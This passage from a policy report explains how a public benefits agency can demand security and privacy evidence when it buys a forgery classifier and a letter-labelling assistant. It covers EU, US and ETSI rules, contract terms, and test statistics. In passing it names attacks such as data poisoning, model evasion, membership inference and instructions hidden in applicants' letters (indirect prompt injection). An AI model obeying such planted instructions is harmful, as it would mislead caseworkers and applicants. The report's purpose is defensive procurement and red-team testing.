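| 5.4.1-2 | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Vendor | Should |
| 5.4.1-3 | Help the operator evaluate changes, for example with preview access | Vendor | Should |

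A vendor could test its classifier once, keep the results to itself, skip new security tests after a major update, and still comply. The agency would still have to test before deployment, and 5.2.3-3 arguably requires it to repeat its evaluations on each updated model it plans to use, but it would have to do this without the vendor's findings.

The standard also doesn't specify a number of tests, pass mark or confidence level, so replaying a short list of old attacks might count as a security assessment. On privacy, it only recommends that threat modelling cover membership inference and that vendors check whether outputs reveal training data. The agency should therefore cite EN 304 223 as a minimum and attach its own claims, with their thresholds. The contract can also make the "should" provisions in the table mandatory with one sentence.

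### US federal purchasing rules

OMB memo M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI systems before deployment and requires an official to accept the risk of each high-impact use. An agency that can't see the model, code or data must test the system another way, such as by querying the service or by giving the vendor evaluation data and collecting the results. Giving the vendor the data is safe only if the vendor commits to its model before receiving it. A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, is meant to keep vendors from locking agencies in.

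The most detailed terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the US government. On 28 September 2026 it issued clause GSAR 552.239-7001 on safeguarding data in large language model systems, and it has had to include the clause in new tenders since 19 October. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which changes its purchasing rules at once and leaves formal rulemaking for later. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), officials can add such changes to existing contracts only "with appropriate consideration", so an agency that adds an evidence clause after signing has to give the contractor something in return.

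The clause applies if a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains. A US agency could use the clause for the letter assistant but not for the image classifier, even though only the classifier was trained on 200,000 people's documents.

Most of the clause is about handling data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must keep government data separate from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends, and not train models on it without express authorisation. These rules can prevent leaks without any test for leakage, because a model can't memorise data it was never trained on. If an agency does authorise training, it needs privacy evidence, which the clause's main duties don't require.

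The clause gives the government a right to test but sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the right to run "automated assessments" for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and that contractors and the public should be able to understand the requirements. A tender that asks only for "robustness" is also unclear about what it requires.

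Two other US efforts are unfinished or leave the detail to later rules. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and build them into its contracts. The requirements must cover risks such as data poisoning and tampering. NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. Its five proposed overlays include one for predictive models like the classifier and one for language model assistants. As of its last update on 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed a concept paper and an annotated outline, but no finished overlay.

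The project's name changed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Anyone looking for American guidance now has to search for both terms. A contract should describe what the system does, so that its scope doesn't depend on either label.

| Text | What it demands |
|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security tests by vendor and operator, with no pass mark; privacy tests only recommended |
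| OMB M-25-21 | Testing before high-impact uses, with no set list of attacks or privacy measurements |
| GSA clause | Mostly data handling and notices; the government may run its own tests |
| Section 1513 | Security requirements that the Defense Department has to develop |
| NIST overlays | Nothing yet |

It is too early to tell how the GSA clause will change purchases. On 28 October, MeriTalk reported that GSA had expanded its agreement for Anthropic's Claude, replacing per-user prices with usage-based pricing at a 40% discount. Other buyers can learn the price from those terms, but not whether GSA obtained evidence about attacks or privacy.

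### Evidence due with the bid

The tender should publish the six-part claims and ask for evidence on each one. For the classifier, that means a list of components with hashes, complete logs of attack tests, and the privacy unit, epsilon and delta with the settings behind them. If a bidder doesn't provide the evidence for a claim, the agency should record that claim as unsupported, even if the bidder has a well-written security policy.

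The tender also needs questions about control:

- Who can change or withdraw each component without the vendor's consent, and how much warning do they give?
- Will the vendor let testers chosen by the agency attack the live system?
- Does any other agreement, including terms that users accept online, restrict testing or publication of the results?
- Which of these promises will the vendor's own suppliers sign?

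The last question matters most for the assistant, because a third company may own its language model. The GSA clause passes duties to subcontractors that handle government data, but Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that contractors may rely on subcontractors' own attestations in appropriate circumstances. The agency shouldn't accept an attestation in place of test results.

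If the vendor's standard online terms forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, the red team's testing could put the agency in breach of contract. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the GSA clause overrides conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements. The agency's contract should override them too.

### The acceptance test

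The agency should make acceptance, and a substantial part of the payment, depend on its own test of the committed version. EN 304 223 requires the vendor to support this testing but doesn't specify how, so the contract can require a practice copy for the red team, an undefended copy as a positive control, and a technician who answers questions within a day.

The test also has to run on the system that staff will use. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for private buyers, recommends doing this during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model doesn't show how the deployed service behaves. The GSA clause lets the government run its own benchmarks on the system as configured for its users and requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide the tools. The agency should insist on working access before it pays, since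 a vendor can try its best and still fail to provide it.

### When the model changes

Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives most of the clause's deadlines, and Zava and FedScoop report others. The last column shows what the benefits agency could ask for instead.

| Event | GSA clause | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor plans a material change, such as replacing the model | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice |
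| Old and new models both available for testing | 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one, with "reasonable efforts" | 60 days |
| Vendor identifies a material change that weakened safeguards or truthfulness | Notice within 7 days | One working day |
| Model's owner announces its retirement | Notice within 5 business days | One working day |
| Security incident that may affect the buyer's data | Notice within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates | 24 hours, then daily updates |

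Thirty days is too short for the assistant because the agency's red team alone needs a month, and staff also have to run the 2,995 sampled letters and decide what to do about any failures. Fifteen days would allow little more than replaying old attacks.

The vendor can't promise more notice than it gets from the model's owner. Zava reports that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. To give the agency its 60 days, a vendor would have had to pass on the message within a day. A vendor that took five business days would have left about 54 days. If a model's owner gives less warning, the agency should suspend the assistant until the replacement passes. Zava also found that OpenAI planned to close its evaluation dashboard the same day, so a buyer using that tool might have had to rebuild its tests while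 moving to a new model. The agency should keep its test letters, attack logs and scoring programs on its own servers.

Testing every update in full would delay urgent security fixes, which EN 304 223 requires vendors to provide where possible. The GSA clause has separate rules for emergency changes. The agency could let the vendor install an emergency fix once staff have replayed the known attacks, provided the full test follows within 30 days. Until that test is done, staff would recheck more of the classifier's decisions by hand.

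The contract should also define when an update is worse. Suppose the agency runs the old and new classifiers on the same 1,000 fresh forgeries, and the old one misses 30 while the new one misses 36. Both pass the rule that allows 38. If they both missed the same 20 forgeries, the old one alone missed 10 and the new one alone missed 16, which makes 26 disagreements. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that the new version would be wrong in at least 16 of the 26 is

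P(X ≥ 16) = Σ C(26, k) / 2²⁶, summed over k from 16 to 26

where C(26, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 26. This comes to about 16%, so the difference could easily be luck. For 18 or more, the chance is below 4%. The agency could therefore reject an update if a result that lopsided would occur less than 5% of the time between equally good versions, even when the update passes the main test.

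### Incidents and suspension

At 25,000 letters a day, the assistant could process 75,000 letters during a 72-hour reporting period. The period starts only when the vendor discovers the incident, so a vendor that never checks its logs may never have anything to report. EN 304 223 requires operators to log system and user actions, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. The agency's contract should require someone to review them.

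The definition of an incident also affects which attacks the agency hears about. According to Mondaq, GSA's June draft covered any incident affecting any contractor that handles government data, while the final clause covers only incidents that involve the model used for the contract and may affect that data. The narrower definition spares officials some irrelevant reports. But if a forger gets past the same classifier at another office, the benefits agency needs to know before its own data is affected. The agency should ask for notice of any successful attack on the version it uses, including attacks on other customers.

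Mondaq also reports that the final clause excludes metadata and logs from the model outputs that count as government data. Without the logs, the agency could not tell how many letters contained a newly discovered attack. Its contract should give it a full copy of the logs and require the vendor to preserve them after an incident. The GSA clause requires preservation for 90 days. MeriTalk adds that a multi-step system must provide a summary of the steps it records, which is not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

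GSA's June draft allowed the government to suspend use of the model until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed performance problems, FedScoop reports. The final clause strengthens that right by allowing suspension at any time. The benefits agency should copy the final version, because under the draft wording it might have to argue about whether a problem was serious while forgeries were getting through.

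The right is useful only if the agency can cope without the system. Checking all 2,000 documents by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 22 caseworkers a day. EN 304 223 recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", which for the classifier means the last version that passed. If that version has the flaw too, the agency will need the caseworkers, so it should plan for them.

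### Ending the contract

The GSA clause requires contractors to help move government data to another service in open or standard formats. When the contract ends, they must delete the data and any custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, indexes, caches and backups, and document the deletion. Zava suggests asking for the format of the deletion record before signing, because a record that lists only uploaded files would omit the rest.

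The classifier's weights matter as much as the scans, because the vendor's epsilon of 8 guarantees applicants little privacy if the weights leak. The contract should therefore forbid the vendor from keeping or reselling the classifier. A signed deletion record can't prove that no copy survives, but it gives the agency a basis for a claim if one turns up.

An applicant may challenge a decision months later, so the agency needs to keep the model version that flagged her passport, the test reports and the logs for as long as its records rules require. Legal 500 advises settling conflicts between deletion and record-keeping before awarding the contract.

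The contract must also specify who pays for the switch. When the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, GSA caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. On a £400,000 order, the contractor would pay at most £100,000, and the buyer would pay any decommissioning costs above that. The agency should estimate the cost of replacing the classifier before accepting a similar cap.

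### Sample terms

These terms cover the classifier and the three-month trial of an assistant that only labels letters. A procurement lawyer would need to adapt them to local law.

1. **Version.** The vendor will supply the classifier whose hash appears in Annex A. A change to the weights, the image-processing software or the score above which a document counts as forged creates a new version.
2. **Acceptance.** After the vendor has committed to the version, the agency will test it on 1,000 forgeries and 1,000 genuine documents that the vendor has not seen. It passes if it accepts no more than 38 forgeries and flags no more than four genuine documents. The vendor has one attempt per version. The agency will withhold 30% of the price until a version passes.
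3. **Standard.** The vendor must comply with ETSI EN 304 223. In provisions 5.2.5-2.1, 5.2.5-3, 5.4.1-2 and 5.4.1-3, "should" means "shall".
4. **Testing.** The agency and its testers may attack the system at any time and publish the results. This term overrides any other agreement, including terms accepted online.
5. **Changes.** The vendor must give 60 days' notice of a new version, with access to both versions. No new version may process applicants' documents until it passes the acceptance test on new documents. The agency may also reject a version that performs significantly worse than the current one under the comparison in Annex B.
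6. **Emergency fixes.** The vendor may install an urgent security fix after the agency has replayed its known attacks. The fix must pass the full test within 30 days.
7. **Training data.** The vendor may not train any model on documents or letters that the agency receives during this contract. It may not give anyone else the classifier, its weights or any model derived from the 200,000 applicants' records.
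8. **Incidents.** The vendor must tell the agency within 24 hours if it learns of a successful attack on this version at any customer, unauthorised access to the weights or scans, or an error in evidence it has supplied. It must then report daily and preserve the logs for at least one year.
9. **Suspension.** The agency may stop using the system at any time, without giving a reason. It pays nothing while the system is suspended because of a failed test, a security incident or an unannounced change.
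10. **Letter assistant.** The assistant may attach labels from the list in Annex C. It may not change a case file, write a note or send a reply. Any new permission requires new tests and a signed change to this contract.
11. **Exit.** Within 30 days of the end of the contract, the vendor must return the agency's data in an open format, delete every copy of the scans and weights in its possession, including backups, and list what it deleted. The agency may keep the accepted versions, test reports and logs to investigate incidents and answer challenges to its decisions.

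## Requiring evidence by law

The agency can insist on an acceptance test because it is a large customer with several bidders. A small town office usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and an applicant whose passport the classifier flags has no contract with the vendor. Legislators can protect both by making evidence a condition of sale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does this for the systems it classes as high-risk.

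### Which systems count as high-risk

According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU laws already regulate, such as a toy or a medical device. Or its intended purpose may fall in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

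If the benefits agency is in an EU country, the vendor's classifier is probably high-risk under the Act, whose list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. The vendor could argue that the classifier judges documents, not eligibility, but draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 weaken that argument. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft treats linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The classifier probably has that influence, since an honest applicant whom it flags has to wait for her money. Having a caseworker make the final decision doesn't change the classification.

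The Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk. One of its examples is sorting incoming documents into categories, so the assistant that only labels letters may be exempt. The vendor decides whether its system qualifies and must document its reasons.

These rules don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The rules for the eight areas now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and that the position of public authorities is unclear. An agency buying in 2026 therefore has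 to get its evidence by contract.

### What Article 15 requires and who checks

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The article lists data poisoning, poisoned third-party models, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Tamponi and colleagues found that it sets no thresholds for any of these.

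The Act does require paperwork that a buyer would want. The vendor must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested in its instructions for use. It must also keep technical documentation, including test logs and signed, dated test reports. But the vendor owes that documentation to the authorities, not to its customers, so the agency's contract should require a copy.

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor has to complete a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Who carries it out depends on the system:

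| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems | A notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved; the vendor may do it instead if it has applied harmonised standards |
| The other seven areas, including public benefits | The vendor |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its existing law, often a notified body |

The vendor would therefore assess the agency's classifier itself, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The mark would show the agency only that the vendor considers its own evidence sufficient. Authorities can demand the documentation later and fine a vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. That gives vendors a reason to keep good records, but authorities are most likely to ask for them after something has gone wrong.

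### What a harmonised standard adds

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Vendors don't have to use one, but if they do, authorities must presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. For a vendor that assesses itself, a good standard would spell out what "appropriate" requires it to do and measure.

The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

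CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, which covers how a company organises its work, including how it manages risk and keeps records. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that it follows a harmonised AI Act standard without ever having tested its classifier against attacks. ETSI's EN 304 223, which the agency cites in its contract, is a European standard but gives no presumption of conformity under the Act.

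The standards for Article 15 are still drafts. The project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, lists a January 2027 edition of prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. According to another DIN page, work on a separate part about accuracy alone began on 4 August 2026, so the committee may be splitting the subject. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists another draft, prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision, which would matter for the agency's classifier.

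In the meantime, vendors can consult a cybersecurity guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which includes a chapter on adversarial attacks. Following it creates no presumption of conformity.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to write a European standard from about six years to four, as Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026) reports. The proposal would also let companies use some intermediate results to show compliance before a standard is finished. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. Even four years is a long time for a list of attacks to stay useful, so these standards will last longer if they describe how to choose and adapt attacks than if they name particular ones.

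### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft standard that supports the cybersecurity part of Article 15 is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). CEN sent it out for comment in May 2026, and a CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date. Even after publication, the Commission would have to cite the standard before it created a presumption of conformity. Bidders can't yet conform to "EN 18282", because the final standard hasn't been published.

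Under the draft, the vendor describes where and how the system operates, identifies its weaknesses and the threats to it, decides which risks are relevant, and chooses measures against them. The draft's definitions cover most of the attacks that worry the agency, including membership inference, which is classed as a confidentiality attack, and instructions hidden in an applicant's letter, which fit the definition of indirect prompt injection. The definition of an adversarial example is too narrow for the agency because it covers only small changes to an input, and a forger who pastes in a new portrait makes a large change. The draft's broader term, "model evasion", could cover that forgery, so the agency should check whether a vendor has tested for adversarial examples or for model evasion more broadly.

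Clause 11 sets the testing requirements. The table pairs the clause's main headings with the questions each part would have to settle for the agency.

| Part of clause 11 | What the agency would need it to settle |
|---|---|
| Life cycle triggers | Does each retraining require a new test? |
| Poisoning resistance testing | Do testers examine the model trained on the complete mixture of old and new data? |
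| Adversarial testing, including attacker knowledge | Do testers know the defence, and can they adapt their attacks to it? |
| Confidentiality testing | Does the report give the detection rate at a low false alarm rate? |
| Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Does this include instructions hidden in letters? |
| Composite and red-team testing | Who chooses the testers, and how long do they have? |
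| Acceptance criteria | What is the pass mark, and at what level of confidence? |

The separate heading for attacker knowledge is a good sign, because more than half of the successful attacks on Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer needed an attacker who knew the defence. No heading mentions prompt injection, although the clause on protective measures has a part on threats to generative AI.

The draft probably leaves the pass marks to the vendor. Its acceptance criteria fill less than a page and must cover every high-risk system, from exam marking to border control. The goal stated in its introduction is an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, the same word that made Article 15 hard to check. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the vendor may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. However, according to its scope, the draft is meant to provide "objective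 criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and Tamponi and colleagues note that harmonised standards are supposed to contain concrete, verifiable specifications. A rule for setting pass marks, such as requiring the vendor to publish them before testing, would meet both requirements without the draft having to specify any numbers.

The public can't easily check, because the free sample of the draft leaves out clause 11 and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the full text from €149.80. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The October proposal includes registers that would make standards supporting EU laws easier to obtain.

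### Review before sale: medical devices in the US

The United States relies less on self-assessment for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a company's evidence before it can sell most devices of moderate or high risk. For the highest-risk devices, the company has to provide scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective. For most others, including much of the AI software that reads medical scans, it only has to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to submit a list of software components and a plan for handling security flaws. The FDA can refuse to review an application that lacks them.

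This has an advantage over the EU's treatment of the agency's classifier, because someone other than the vendor decides whether the evidence is enough, before anyone relies on the product. But FDA reviewers mostly read the results of tests that the company ran or paid for, so a company that had seen its test data in advance could still mislead them. Comparison with an older device also carries over any gaps in the older device's testing.

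The FDA also has to deal with models that change after approval. In December 2022 Congress allowed it to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. Under FDA guidance from 2024, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will make each one and test it against pass marks set in advance, and assesses the risks. Once the plan is approved, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application.

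A plan for the agency's classifier might let the vendor retrain whenever a country issues a new passport design, using examples from the issuing authority. The vendor could release the new version if it passed the contract's acceptance test on fresh documents, but the plan would have to limit the number of attempts. Replacing the third-party image network would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

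The AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that continue to learn, changes that the vendor planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. For a benefits classifier, the vendor both writes the plan and approves it.

### Assessing a system continuously

A planned update covers changes that the vendor makes. It doesn't help when the world changes around a frozen model, for example because forgers buy a better printer. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification numbered TS 104 008 and published in January, addresses both problems by replacing the occasional audit with automated measurement:

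1. The organisation lists the laws, standards and customer demands that the system has to meet.
2. It translates them into metrics that software can compute, each with a threshold.
3. The software keeps collecting evidence from the system and compares each result with its threshold.
4. The software updates the system's conformity status, which the assessor can withdraw.
5. If the status changes, someone corrects the fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

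The vendor can run this itself, or an outside party can, with or without a certificate at the end. One of ETSI's worked examples involves monitoring a support-ticket assistant, similar to the agency's letter assistant, for leaks of personal information. ETSI acknowledges that the Act does not require continuous assessment, but expects future harmonised standards to require it.

For the classifier, the agency already has what it needs. The test forgeries that it mixes into each day's documents give it a fresh result on 1,000 forgeries every 20 working days, or 12 results a year. The obvious threshold is the one from the acceptance test, with a suspension if the classifier misses more than 38. However, a classifier that misses 3% of forgeries has about a 6% chance of exceeding 38 in any one round. Over 12 rounds, the chance that the agency suspends a perfectly good classifier at least once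 is

1 − (1 − 0.062)^12

or about 54%. Raising the threshold to 44 lowers this to about 7% a year. The cost is slower detection. If the classifier deteriorated until it missed 5%, it would still pass a round about one time in five, and two rounds in a row about one time in 20. The agency would usually notice within two months, but a regulator that simply applied the premarket threshold every month would punish good vendors. Anyone who writes continuous assessment into law has to set thresholds for repeated tests separately.

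Automated assessment also favours measures that software can count, such as the number of test forgeries a system misses. But a program that replays the same attacks every night only repeats a fixed set of tests. Continuous assessment would therefore need skilled people to devise new attacks, and the agency would still have to pay them.

### Four options for a legislator

A legislator who wants more than the AI Act offers could write numerical limits into the law, as Levy and Perl propose for failure rates. Such limits can work where testers can sample the relevant cases. For example, a law could require a classifier to reject at most 1% of genuine documents, at 95% confidence, on documents drawn after the vendor has committed to its model. Numerical limits work much less well for attacks. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, GPT-5.5 would have met a 1% limit against the fixed list of attacks but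 far exceeded it against revised attacks. The law would also have to specify the attackers' skill, tools and number of attempts, and legislators would have to update these as AI attackers improve. A limit on epsilon is easier to write, but it means little unless the law also specifies the privacy unit.

Mandatory outside testing would stop vendors from choosing lenient testers or hiding bad results, provided they didn't pick and pay the tester. The main obstacle is capacity. At the rate of Barrett and colleagues' safety case review, reviewing 1,000 systems would take more than 330 person-years, and each new version might need another review. The expense is easiest to justify for harms that nobody can undo, such as a leaked address. The AI Act uses a different criterion, requiring outside assessment of some biometric systems but not of an assistant that can open benefit files.

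Requiring vendors to disclose test results costs less than requiring them to meet a threshold, and legislators don't have to know what the right threshold is. The law could prescribe what vendors report, including the number of attacks and successes, the attempts per target, the testers' tools, the version tested and the privacy unit. Kaur's review of leading developers' public documents suggests that vendors won't do this voluntarily. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires one kind of disclosure. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers it covers have had to give an early warning of actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

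But disclosure protects only people who can act on it, such as an agency that can choose another vendor. A person applying for benefits can't go to a different benefits office. Full attack logs would also help attackers, so the law could make the counts public and release the logs only to buyers and regulators.

Liability lets a court judge the vendor after harm occurs, using facts that no legislator could have known in advance. It also gives vendors a reason to test beyond the legal minimum, at least if they could afford to pay damages. Liability is a poor remedy for privacy harms, because victims may never learn of them, and someone in the former wife's position would struggle to prove that the classifier revealed her application.

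A law that penalizes missing safeguards doesn't require prosecutors to trace a harm to its cause, but it must specify which safeguards it requires. Mondaq reports that on 30 September 2026 Italy introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI. If the law requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, a prosecutor will struggle to prove that a particular test was inadequate.

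Liability for false evidence is easier to enforce. If a vendor claims an epsilon of 2 and an audit shows that it is at least 3, the claim is wrong whether or not anyone has suffered harm. A court could check the claim with the vendor's code and training logs. This works only if a disclosure rule requires vendors to make precise claims.

A legislator could therefore begin with procedural requirements, which go out of date more slowly than numerical limits. The AI Act already requires signed test reports. A short amendment could require each report to state the property, threat model, metric, threshold, confidence and scope, and to show that the vendor committed to the model before anyone drew the test data. Regulators could add numerical limits later, sector by sector, once the reports showed what good systems can achieve.
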